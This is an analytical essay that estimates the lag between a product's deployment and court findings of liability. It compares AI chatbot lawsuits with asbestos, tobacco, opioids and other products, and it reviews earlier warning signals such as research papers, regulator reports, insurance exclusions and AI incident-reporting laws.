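The first addiction suits against Instagram came 11.3 years after its launch. Garcia and the Raines sued within three years of the chatbots' launch, partly because lawyers had already built the case against a similar industry. Garcia was represented by the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 to sue over young people's use of social media. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for defendants, traces the chatbot claims back to the social media cases. Lawyers had taken years to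 get a judge to accept that a plaintiff can sue over an app's design, but Garcia could use that theory from the start. Section 230 was also a weaker obstacle, because a chatbot's words do not come from another user, and the statute was not among the main arguments in Garcia's case.

ChatGPT also spread quickly. It had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, less than three years after launch, according to an OpenAI figure cited in the petition to group the California cases. At that scale, an injury that affects one user in a million would happen hundreds of times. The injuries that lawyers chose were also sudden. Garcia sued eight months after her son's death, the Raines less than five months after Adam's, and the Tumbler Ridge families eleven weeks after the shooting. By contrast, a smoker's cancer took decades to develop, and parents might take years to connect a child's depression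 with Instagram.

The most unusual reason is the evidence. A chatbot keeps a written record of what it told the user, often on a phone or computer that the family can open. Nobody could reconstruct everything that a teenager saw on Instagram. But Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. With such a log, a parent can identify the injury and blame somebody for it in an afternoon, and a lawyer can judge the strength of the claim before spending money on it.

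The family does not always control the evidence, though. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read her son's messages from his last minutes but she could not. Character Technologies had claimed the messages as confidential "trade secrets". Purdue made the same claim about its sales scripts.

A log can also help the defence. The Raines say that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, which suggests that the company could have known he was in danger. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and that he had shown signs of suicidal thinking before he used it. Both accounts can be true, and while the log records what ChatGPT wrote, a jury still has to decide whether Adam would have lived without it. Carol Ernst lost her Vioxx award on the same question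 of specific causation.

How quickly these cases appear to have reached court depends partly on which product's release they are measured from. Many of the California claims concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Raines sued 15 months after that release, but 33 months after the release of ChatGPT. A drug maker sells the same pill for years, while OpenAI replaces its models often. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten days after the court paused the cases about it.

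## Estimating the lag, and what an absence of judgments shows

By the end of November 2026, people had been using ChatGPT for four years, and no court had found OpenAI liable for an injury. That could mean the product is fairly safe, or only that courts need more than four years to find otherwise. Records of dangerous products can help show which explanation is right, provided they include products whose victims are still waiting for a judgment. Asbestos belongs in the comparison because it has drawn more separate lawsuits in American courts than any other product.

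### Asbestos

According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, companies began mining asbestos, a fibrous mineral used for insulation, at Thetford in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs. In 1930 two government investigators published a study of 363 British asbestos workers. Of those employed for 20 years or more, 66% had asbestosis, compared with none of those employed for less than four years.

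The first American lawsuit against makers of asbestos products was filed in December 1966. Ward Stephenson, a Texas lawyer, brought it for Claude Tomplait, who had asbestosis, and lost before a jury in May 1969, according to *Asbestos Litigation Service*, a listing by the law firm Kazan, McClain, Satterley, Lyons, Greenwood & Oberman. That October, Stephenson sued for Tomplait's co-worker Clarence Borel, who had been installing insulation since 1936. Borel testified that the men on his jobs believed the dust "dissolves as it hits your lungs". He died before the trial, but the jury found six manufacturers liable and put the damages at $79,436.

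In *Clarence Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), Judge Wisdom, writing for the Fifth Circuit, upheld the verdict. Ten years earlier, in a smoker's case, he had written that a manufacturer did not insure against unknowable risks. In Borel's case he wrote that a manufacturer must keep up with the science and test its product, and the evidence on asbestos went back half a century. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1974, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation*. By 2002 an estimated 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims, according to the Institute for Legal Reform, a business group that campaigns against such litigation.

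### Thirteen products on one clock

The table gives the years from each product's deployment to four court events. A plus sign means the event had not happened within that many years, so only a minimum is known. The sign ≤ means the event had happened by then, possibly earlier. "Final judgment" here means a final result against the maker or the public body that used the system.

| Product (deployment) | First lawsuit | First ruling | First liability finding | Final judgment |
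|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible injuries** | | | | |
| Robodebt (2016) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Ford Pinto (1970) | ≤7 | ≤7.4 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| MiDAS (2013) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 9.0+ | 9.0+ |
| Tesla Autopilot (2015) | 0.8 | ≤7.5 | 9.8 | 11.2+ |
| GM ignition switch (2002) | ≤9 | ≤13 | 13+ | 13+ |
| Horizon (1999) | 17 | ≤8 | 20 | 21 |
| **Slow injuries or disputed causes** | | | | |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.0+ | 4.0+ |
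| Character.AI (2022) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.1+ | 4.1+ |
| Vioxx (1999) | 2.3 | ≤6.3 | 6.3 | 8.5+ |
| Instagram (2010) | 11.3 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 16.2+ |
| OxyContin (1996) | 5 | ≤7 | 23+ | 23+ |
| Cigarettes (1899) | 55 | 56 | 89 | 102 |
| Asbestos (1879) | 87 | ≤94 | ≤94 | 95 |

Some entries involve a choice. The liability column counts the first finding even if a higher court later reversed it, as happened with Vioxx and cigarettes, because that finding alerted the public. Horizon's first ruling came before the subpostmasters' own lawsuit, when the Post Office sued Lee Castleton and won. GM has no liability finding because the jury that called its switch dangerous also decided that it had not caused the crash. OxyContin's entry stops at 23 years, when Purdue's bankruptcy halted the lawsuits. Counting the company's 2007 guilty plea as a finding would shorten it to 11 years, but that plea concerned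 what Purdue told doctors, not its responsibility for injuries.

Silicone breast implants and Bendectin are missing because large studies did not support plaintiffs' claims that these products caused their illnesses. Hair relaxers are missing because they have no clear launch date and the science on whether they cause harm is unsettled.

Medians and ranges for the products that reached each event are as follows.

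| Group | First lawsuit | First ruling | First liability finding | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 5 (0.8–87) | 7.4 (2.4–94) | 12.7 (3.4–94), 8 products | 21 (3.4–102), 5 products |
| Visible injuries | 4.8 (0.8–17) | 7.5 (2.4–13) | 8.6 (3.4–20), 4 products | 10.7 (3.4–21), 3 products |
| Slow or disputed | 5 (2.1–87) | 7 (2.7–94) | 52 (6.3–94), 4 products | 98.5 (95–102), 2 products |

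The medians for lawsuits and rulings are upper limits because several of the dates used to calculate them are upper limits. The two groups differ little in the time to a lawsuit or ruling, but greatly in the time to a finding of liability. People who blame a product for a slow or disputed injury may sue about as early as crash victims do, but they have much more trouble winning.

I put the chatbots in the second group although the deaths were sudden, because the argument in court is about what caused them.

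### Counting the products that are still waiting

The 12.7-year median time to a first liability finding leaves out five products that have had none. This makes the lag look shorter than it is, because a product with no finding after 23 years is evidence of a long wait. Counting that product as if it had a finding at 23 years would also be wrong. Statisticians call such cases censored, and they also occur in medical trials that end with some patients still alive.

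The usual solution is a survival curve, S(t). Here it is the estimated probability that a harmful product has had no liability finding t years after deployment. It starts at 1 and drops only when a finding occurs. At each of those times, n is the number of products still waiting just before it and d is the number that get a finding. The share that keeps waiting is 1 − d/n, and S(t) is the product of all those shares up to time t:

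S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

A censored product counts in n until its record stops, and then drops out without lowering the curve. Robodebt has the earliest finding, at 3.4 years, when all 13 products are still in n, so S becomes 12/13, or 0.92. ChatGPT and Character.AI are censored at 4.0 and 4.1 years, so n is 10 when Vioxx has its finding at 6.3 years.

| Years | Product with a finding | Still waiting (n) | Share that keeps waiting | S(t) |
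|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | Robodebt | 13 | 12/13 | 0.92 |
| 6.3 | Vioxx | 10 | 9/10 | 0.83 |
| 7.4 | Pinto | 9 | 8/9 | 0.74 |
| 9.8 | Autopilot | 7 | 6/7 | 0.63 |
| 15.5 | Instagram | 5 | 4/5 | 0.51 |
| 20 | Horizon | 4 | 3/4 | 0.38 |
| 89 | Cigarettes | 2 | 1/2 | 0.19 |
| 94 | Asbestos | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The curve first falls below one half at 20 years, so the median wait is 20 years instead of 12.7. The median is 9.8 years for the six products with visible injuries and 89 years for the other seven. The 89-year figure indicates little more than a long wait, because no product in that group has a finding between 15.5 and 89 years.

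The launch dates of cigarettes and asbestos are uncertain. Counting from 1920 gives a lag of 68 years for cigarettes, and counting from 1936, when Borel began work, gives a lag of at most 37 years for asbestos, but neither change affects the curve before year 23.

Given that ChatGPT has gone four years without a finding, the curve puts the chance that it goes ten at S(10)/S(4), or 0.63/0.92, which is about 0.69. The chance of a first finding against OpenAI between late 2026 and late 2032 is therefore about 31%.

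This is probably too low, because it doesn't account for the lawsuits already filed. Seven of the products have dates for both the first lawsuit and the first finding. The median gap is 4.2 years, with a range from less than a year for Robodebt to 34 years for cigarettes. Adding 4.2 years to the date of the Raines' suit, August 2025, gives late 2029. But that median again leaves out the products with lawsuits and no finding. Including them with the survival method raises the median to about seven years, which gives 2032. The quickest ordinary result would come around September 2028, since the federal median from filing to a jury trial is 37 months. A first finding between late 2028 and 2032 would therefore be unremarkable, if OpenAI does not settle first.

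Settlements also weaken the curve's assumption that products that drop out have the same later chance of a judgment as those that remain. The assumption is reasonable for ChatGPT, which drops out only because the record ends in 2026, but doubtful for a maker that pays to end its cases. Michigan settled over MiDAS, GM paid crash victims through a fund, Purdue went bankrupt, and Character Technologies settled and then filed for bankruptcy. People watching the courts for a warning may never see a liability finding about any of the four.

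The better calculation for that person keeps all four in the waiting group indefinitely, which raises S(10) from 0.63 to 0.67 and S(20) from 0.38 to about 0.50.

### What the thirteen products leave out

Most people know about these products because their victims reached a court, or at least a newspaper. Harms that never got that far are missing from the sample, and including any of them would lengthen the estimated lag. But writers like to tell the story of cigarettes because it took so long, and this selection pushes the estimate up.

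The RAND survey found that few injured people sue. Cranor's *Protecting early warners and late victims* cites an estimate that 4% or fewer of people injured by clear medical malpractice even approach a lawyer. A product that draws few claims can still lose a case, since one determined plaintiff is enough. It is much less likely to lose one if its victims have ordinary illnesses and no reason to suspect the product.

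The table also makes the lag look short for recent products. A system launched in 2016 can appear only if somebody noticed its harm and sued within ten years, as happened with Robodebt. A product from the same year that causes a cancer in 2045 would be missing.

The curve also rests on very few products. Greenwood's formula, a standard way of estimating the uncertainty in a survival curve, gives a 95% range of roughly 0.34 to 0.92 for S(10), the share of harmful products that still have no finding against them after ten years. Even that range assumes the products are independent of one another, which they are not. ChatGPT and Character.AI face overlapping legal theories, and the lawyers suing over chatbots learned from the ones suing over Instagram. The curve supports saying that the lag is often more than a decade, but not that it is 20 years.

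### The Federal Judicial Center's list

Lists compiled by others for different purposes offer a check. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, surveyed 50 mass torts using information up to the end of 1998. Spiro, Witcher and colleagues chose them from the legal literature and from suggestions by judges and professors (*Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Case Congregations*), so this list too favours litigation that became well known. Twenty-six of the 50 concerned injuries from products sold over a long period.

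Three that are not in the table have usable dates for a win by a plaintiff:

- The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, went on sale in 1971, and a jury made the first award in 1975, a year after American sales had stopped.
- Highly absorbent tampons, which plaintiffs blamed for toxic shock syndrome, appeared in the mid-1970s, and an appeals court upheld a $300,000 verdict in 1983.
- DES, the pregnancy drug, dates from about 1947, and New York's highest court upheld a $500,000 verdict in 1982.

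That makes lags of about 4, 8 and 35 years, the last two of which are maximums. Adding them to the thirteen products lowers the median wait from 20 years to 15.5, and S(10) from 0.63 to 0.57.

But this repeats the selection problem, because those three were listed for having a verdict. The same survey covers products that clearly injured people but had no reported damages award. The Björk-Shiley heart valve, sold from 1979 to 1986, could fracture inside the patient. Doctors and others had reported about 300 deaths, and the manufacturer settled every fracture case. A pacemaker wire sold from 1988 could break through its insulation and pierce the heart. Felbatol, an epilepsy drug launched in 1993, could cause a fatal anaemia, and its maker settled most claims as a group. Adding these three products as cases censored at the end of 1998 or at settlement returns the median to 20 years and S(10)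 to 0.63.

The exact match is luck, but the size of the changes is more instructive. Including three products with verdicts lowered the median by more than four years, and including three without verdicts raised it by the same amount.

The survey also shows that early results were a poor predictor of later ones. Merrell, the maker of the cholesterol drug MER/29, won the first three trials, although the drug had reportedly harmed at least 5,000 people, but later juries tended to side with patients. Makers of blood-clotting products won 14 of the 16 HIV-infection cases that reached a verdict, though nobody seriously disputed that contaminated products could transmit the virus. The juries were deciding whether the companies could have prevented the infections and which company's product had infected each patient.

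Tampon litigation is the best example of courts working fairly quickly. Spiro and colleagues report that manufacturers added warnings and changed materials after the first verdicts, and that far fewer women then fell ill.

### Europe's late lessons

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* measures the lag differently, from the first credible warning to, usually, government action. For asbestos in Britain, that period runs from Deane's report in 1898 to the government's decision in 1998 to ban the last type. Courts play little part in many of the histories, and the wait can be long even when they are involved. Cranor describes how people poisoned by mercury at Minamata in Japan waited almost fifty years, from 1956 to 2004, for fair compensation and legal recognition of who was responsible.

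The Agency's editors collected failures, so lags of a century for asbestos and half a century for Minamata don't show that 20 years is optimistic. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in every case in the first volume, there was an early warning and nobody took preventive action. This excluded hazards that officials dealt with early. The histories are good evidence that a lag of several decades can happen, but almost no evidence of how often it does.

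The table and both lists also omit any harm that nobody has yet traced to its product.

### The 1996 forecast

The third list is a forecast, published in *Predicting Future Sources of Mass Toxic Tort Litigation* (Foran, Goldstein and colleagues, 1996). The ILSI Risk Science Institute brought together a group of scientists, doctors, lawyers and a retired judge to predict where mass litigation over toxic substances would come from in the next five to ten years. The group also included executives from Coca-Cola and a soft drinks trade association, and a retired adviser to Dow Chemical.

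The group named kinds of sources, not particular products: new technologies that companies rush to market, better ways of detecting tiny amounts of a substance, better ways of tracing a substance to its maker, products whose safety tests miss things, and products that damage the environment. They developed the example of genetic technology most fully. They also listed traits that make a lawsuit more likely, such as a dreaded disease, children among the victims, exposure that people did not choose, and a rich defendant that the public already dislikes.

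Some of this came true quickly. The diet drug combination fen-phen was off the market by the end of 1997, after doctors found heart valve damage in patients, and more than 3,000 people had made claims by the end of 1998. Regulators had approved the two ingredients separately more than twenty years earlier, and doctors later prescribed them together, so this was the kind of gap in testing that the group had in mind. Vioxx was another example, because smaller trials had not detected its heart risk. The group also mentioned petrol additives, and water suppliers later sued oil companies over one, MTBE, that had leaked into groundwater. Genetic technology, the group's leading example, accounts for none of the thirteen products in the table.

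The forecast is hard to score because it gave no probabilities or dates, and its categories are so broad that most later mass torts fit one. Chatbots, which came thirty years later, fit rather well because companies released them quickly under strong commercial pressure, the victims in the best-known cases are teenagers, and the defendants are rich. Opioids fit less well, since many of the people who died had misused the drug, and OxyContin went on sale in the year the forecast came out. Experts could describe what a future mass tort would look like, but a buyer in 1996 could not have learned from them which product to avoid.

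### What an absence of judgments is worth

Suppose there are 200 products, half seriously harmful and half harmless, and nobody knows which are which. Suppose also that courts never rule against a harmless one. If S is 0.9 after some number of years, 90 of the harmful products still have no judgment against them, and neither do the 100 harmless ones. A product picked at random from those 190 has a 47% chance of being harmful, down from 50%. If S is 0.3, 30 harmful and 100 harmless products have no judgment against them, and the chance is 23%.

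This is Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the probability of serious harm before anyone checks the court records, then the probability after t years without a judgment is

pS / (pS + 1 − p)

where S is the value of the survival curve at t. The next table applies the rule to the thirteen products, starting from p = 0.5. The last two columns use the version of the curve in which a settled product never gets a finding.

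| Years without a liability finding | S | Probability of serious harm | S, if settled products never get a finding | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Four years without a finding lowers the estimated chance of serious harm by two percentage points. For someone who started out nearly convinced that the product was safe, the drop is less than one point, from 10% to 9.3%. S does not fall to 0.3 until the 89th year, so on this record a product would have to go that long without a finding to reach the 23% in the first example.

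If some harmful products can never produce a judgment, because each injury looks like an ordinary illness or because customers have to go to arbitration, a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety. If half of harmful products are like this and S is 0.3 for the other half, 65 of every 100 harmful products still have clean records. A clean record then lowers the probability of harm only from 50% to 39%, compared with 23% in the simple calculation.

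Researchers have made the same mistake with medical evidence. Grandjean points out in *Science for precautionary decision-making* that people often take a study with no statistically significant result as proof that there is no hazard. Judge Wisdom's opinion in Borel's case describes a 1945 study of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, in which researchers found three cases of asbestosis and called the work "relatively safe". But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to show. In the terms used here, S was still close to 1, so the study could hardly have found much.

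### When courts blame a harmless product

Courts do sometimes rule against products that did not cause the injury. That changes the calculation, because some harmless products will now have a judgment against them too. Let F be the chance that a harmless product still has a clean record after t years. The formula becomes

pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

and the earlier version is the special case F = 1. With p = 0.5, S = 0.3 and F = 0.9, the probability of harm after a clean record is 25% instead of 23%. A clean record reassures slightly less, since harmless products no longer always have one. If F ever fell as low as S, a clean record would carry no information at all.

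False alarms have a larger effect on what a judgment shows. With S = 0.63 and F = 0.95 at ten years, a product with a judgment against it has an 88% chance of being harmful if half of all products are harmful. If only one product in ten is harmful, the chance drops to about 45%, because harmless products then outnumber harmful ones nine to one, which gives juries more chances to be wrong. So when a verdict goes against a product that few experts suspected, people should check the evidence before replacing the product.

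Nobody knows the real value of F. For three of the 26 products in the Federal Judicial Center's survey, general causation was still unclear after years of litigation. These were Bendectin, the herbicide Agent Orange, and computer keyboards that plaintiffs blamed for wrist and arm injuries. Plaintiffs won very little at trial over any of them. Foran and colleagues describe how false alarms can spread. Patients' stories accumulate, lawsuits follow, and courts may decide the first cases years before anyone finishes the research that could settle the question.

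Regulators' false alarms have been studied more. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation, and judged only four to be false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Another third were undecided, and because Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only when there was high confidence that no harm existed, four is a minimum. Their count also covers government action, whereas a jury hearing one sick person's case applies a different standard of proof.

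### How much grows while the courts are working

A long lag matters more for a product that is spreading quickly. The shortest lag to a liability finding in the table is Robodebt's, at 3.4 years. If use doubles every year, then even with a lag that short, about ten times as many people (2^3.4 ≈ 10.6) would be using the product at the time of the finding as at launch. More than half of all use before the finding would have taken place in the last year.

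Cigarettes spread much more slowly. Consumption per American adult rose about seventyfold between 1900 and 1955, doubling about every nine years. A product whose use doubles every year grows by the same factor in 3.4 years as cigarettes did in about thirty.

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and ten times that number would be most of humanity. The number of users therefore cannot keep doubling for long, although each user may keep using it more, and for more serious things. Once a product has reached most of its market, the effect of a slow court is better measured in years of use at full scale than in doublings.

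AI products also change during the wait for a judgment. In the 3.4 years from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to April 2026, OpenAI released at least 13 more models, about one every three months: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but a verdict about it could still be useful if the fault lay in something that later models share, such as how the service responds to a user who mentions suicide. If the fault was specific to GPT-4o, the warning would come after the danger had passed, as it did with the Dalkon Shield. A new model can also have a fault that the old one lacked, and people may assume it is safe because of the old one's clean record.

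S also depends on which release date we count from. ChatGPT launched four years ago and has had no liability finding, which gives an S of 0.92. For a model released three months ago, S is 1, because none of the thirteen products had a finding that early, and Bayes' rule then leaves the prior probability unchanged. If a developer replaces its main model every few months, courts may never rule on a model while it is still the one people are using.

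## Signals that come before a judgment

A warning about an AI model is most useful while people are still using the model, so it will usually have to come from somewhere other than a court. Most products have earlier signals. Grossman and Ramberg's *Addictive software design litigation* describes the usual order for insurers: companies adopt a product widely, scientists ask how it might cause harm, regulators take an interest, lawyers develop a legal theory, and then many lawsuits follow. Asbestos fits this order more closely than chatbots do.

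### Scientific papers

Grossman and Ramberg work for Moody's, which in 2024 bought Praedicat, a company that tells liability insurers which products might become the next asbestos. Praedicat's software searches journals for hypotheses that a commercial product injures people, and by 2014 it covered more than 24,000 biomedical journals (Bermuda:Re, *Praedicat will mine for 'footprints' of casualty risk*, 2014). The software tracks each hypothesis as the number of papers on it grows from one or two to as many as 500, Praedicat's chief executive, Robert Reville, told Fitzpatrick (2021) in *Taming the Casualty Industry*.

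The company Praedicat tries to forecast when research will be strong enough for a judge to admit expert testimony based on it. It calls the early stage, when there are a handful of papers, "emerging interest". In "emerging damage", researchers are working out who is hurt and how. "Emerging litigation" begins when the evidence may be good enough for a court. Its *Why Science Matters to Casualty Actuaries* (2016) starts from more than 100,000 substances in commercial use, of which scientists were studying about 10,000, and narrows them to 200 or 300 worth an insurer's attention.

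Reville said in 2014 that Praedicat's software could spot a hypothesis an average of seven years before the public became aware of the danger. Praedicat got that figure by running its method on past disputes, and it measures the lead time to public awareness, not to the first lawsuit.

The time between an early signal and litigation varies a great deal from case to case. Praedicat's history of asbestos starts with a 1924 medical article, 42 years before the first lawsuit against the makers. According to Grossman and Ramberg's *Addictive software litigation*, Praedicat's software flagged addictive software design in 2018, about three and a half years before the first addiction suits and eight years before the first verdicts. Instagram was already eight years old by then, so although the signal was early for insurers, it came late for the first teenagers who used the app. The science on chemicals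 that interfere with hormones goes back more than fifty years, but Praedicat researchers Grossman and Loughran count the DES cases as the only litigation over such chemicals until recently.

The forecasts can help in judging scale. In 2022 David Loughran estimated that mass litigation over addictive software would cost about $15 billion across the economy, with a 5% chance of more than $70 billion. In 2026 Meta alone agreed to pay the states up to $18 billion, although that money settles consumer protection claims and doesn't compensate injured people.

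Moody's says it found early signals for every mass litigation within its scope since 2012, and names nine examples, including talcum powder, opioids and hair relaxers. It doesn't give a false alarm rate. Its software now tracks over 300 emerging risks. If only those nine had led to mass litigation, that would be about 3% of the list in fourteen years. The true share may be higher, since the nine are only examples and more cases may follow. But even if a list that long includes every future scandal, it can still be a poor guide to whether any one product will end up in court.

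Praedicat's own staff wrote in Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, that at least a dozen completely new hypotheses reach the major journals every year and that most never grow into large literatures. Writing there in 2021, they advised insurers against restricting cover at the "emerging interest" stage, because most of the suspected products are probably safe. An early version of Praedicat's model was more selective. The company's *The Golden Age of Casualty* (2015) listed 24 likely sources of litigation and left out electromagnetic fields and carbon nanotubes, two popular worries that have not become major mass torts since.

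The method also misses any harm that medical researchers have no reason to study. No journal article could have revealed the fault in Horizon or the arithmetic behind Robodebt. Studies usually come before lawsuits, but Megan Garcia sued over a chatbot before anyone had completed a large study of chatbots and suicide.

### Injury claims reported to a regulator

Companies often hear about injuries long before scientists do, because injured customers write to them. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 to get that information to NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, after treads peeled off Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers in crashes that killed more than 200 Americans.

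In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, emailed NHTSA about 21 tyre failures in the company's claims files, but NHTSA did not open an investigation until May 2000. Some of the lawyers suing over the tyres had seen a pattern of failures by 1996. The New York Times reported in 2001 that they had kept it from NHTSA because an investigation that found no defect would have hurt their cases.

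Since 2003, large carmakers have had to tell NHTSA every quarter about each claim that a defect killed or injured someone, and to supply totals for complaints and warranty repairs. Reports are due within 60 days of the quarter's end, so a claim that arrives in early January can reach NHTSA as late as the end of May, still much sooner than a court would rule. Carmakers must report even the claims they later settle in secret. The public can see the death and injury claims, but most of the other data is confidential.

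GM was sending in these reports during the years when NHTSA twice declined to investigate the Cobalt. An audit published by the Transportation Department's inspector general in June 2015 explains part of the failure. A car has about 15,000 components, but carmakers had to sort their reports into 24 categories, with wide discretion over which to use. NHTSA did not check that the reports were complete or correct. Its analysts did not follow standard statistical practice, so they could not tell a real trend from random variation. A single employee first screened the public's complaints and set aside about 90% of them.

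Because nobody was checking, a carmaker could also leave claims out of its reports for years. In November 2014 Honda admitted that it had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury since 2003, and NHTSA fined it $70 million.

The Act therefore solved the problem of collecting claims, but reading them remained a problem. Claims are also only allegations, and publicity about a suspected defect brings in more of them, as it did with Audi. OpenAI and Character Technologies have no comparable duty, so if a family complains to either company and settles without suing, the company does not have to tell a regulator.

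### Court filings and discovery documents

Anyone can read a complaint soon after a plaintiff files it. For the thirteen products in the previous section, the median time from deployment to the first lawsuit was five years, compared with 20 years to a liability finding. Reinsurance News reports that Moody's uses court filings to track new litigation for insurers. In March 2026, Moody's counted more than 4,000 suits over addictive software against 166 companies, including makers of video games, betting apps and chatbots.

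The number of lawsuits is a bad measure of danger, though. Insurance Journal (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found nearly eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Gallagher classes another 10.2% as personal injury, but these cases concern matters such as misuse of personal data, not deaths or illness.

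Business groups argue that even real injury suits mislead the public. The American Tort Reform Association's *The Junk Science Playbook 2026* (2026) calls mass torts a profit-driven enterprise that increasingly relies on "manufactured science". The breast implant litigation supports that view. The litigation over the weedkiller Roundup complicates it, because there the evidence of interference with the science was against the manufacturer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, Roundup's main active ingredient, as a probable cause of cancer in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency judged that it probably does not cause cancer. Drabiak (2019), in *Roundup Litigation*, attributes part of the conflicting evidence to corporate strategies for influencing it.

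Discovery made those strategies public. In March 2017, seventeen months before the first jury verdict, a federal judge unsealed emails in which a scientist at Monsanto, Roundup's maker, suggested that staff could ghostwrite research for outside academics to sign. In late 2025 a journal retracted an influential review of glyphosate's safety from 2000, partly because of what the litigation had revealed about Monsanto's role in writing it. Until then, anyone scanning the literature would have counted that review as evidence of safety.

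Discovery documents are the most reliable signal before a verdict, because they record what a company knew before it had a lawsuit to defend. GM announced its recall ten months after a deposition, without any verdict against it. These documents don't settle causation, however. An email about ghostwriting shows that a company distorted the evidence, but glyphosate could still turn out to be harmless. Many documents also stay under protective orders, and a plaintiff's lawyers choose which ones to show a judge.

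### What insurers exclude and what they charge

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a danger, so a change in what they will cover can be a warning. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. The first lawsuit against the makers of asbestos products came 48 years later.

American insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, issued three optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any system that learns from data and can create text, images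 or code. W. R. Berkley went further, with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI damage.

Insurers may not use the wording even after it is approved. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. AIG had told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its own exclusions immediately, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

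Other insurers sell AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations where insurers had taken some public position, about 53% were offers of cover and 20% were exclusions. The rest were "silent", meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor rule it out. The figures come from marketing and public filings, and Leung and colleagues warn that they don't predict which claims insurers would pay.

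The asbestos refusals and the AI exclusions are less alike as signals than they look. Life insurers in 1918 were reacting to the health of people in a known trade. Insurers are excluding AI mainly because they can't price the risk. Mosaic Insurance called the output of large language models "a black box". In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" on AI (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

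Insurers also worry about many claims arriving together. Insurance works when losses are mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers can cover the losses of a few. If thousands of businesses rely on one developer's model, a single fault could lead all of them to file claims at once. An insurer might sensibly exclude that risk even if it thought the model was safer than most software.

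Insurance prices could be more informative than exclusions because they can differ between products. The start-up Testudo told S&P Global that it can quote a price for generative AI cover within an hour, based partly on which company supplies the underlying model. If Testudo published those prices, buyers could compare developers. But the company also scans American litigation data to see where liability comes from, so its prices partly repeat information that outsiders can already get from the courts. General rises in liability premiums are even less informative. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) reports that premiums rose most steeply for technology risks in early 2026, when liability cover was getting more expensive for many customers.

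Insurers have less reason to study a harm they don't expect to pay for. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that certain insurers had no duty to defend Meta in the social media cases, because the plaintiffs alleged deliberate conduct and the policies covered accidents. Meta said it would appeal.

### Laws that require incident reports

An incident report reaches a regulator without waiting for a scientist, a plaintiff or an insurer. States enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, but few of them require developers to report dangerous failures. The main duties are these:

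| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Original start 2 August 2026; EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 |

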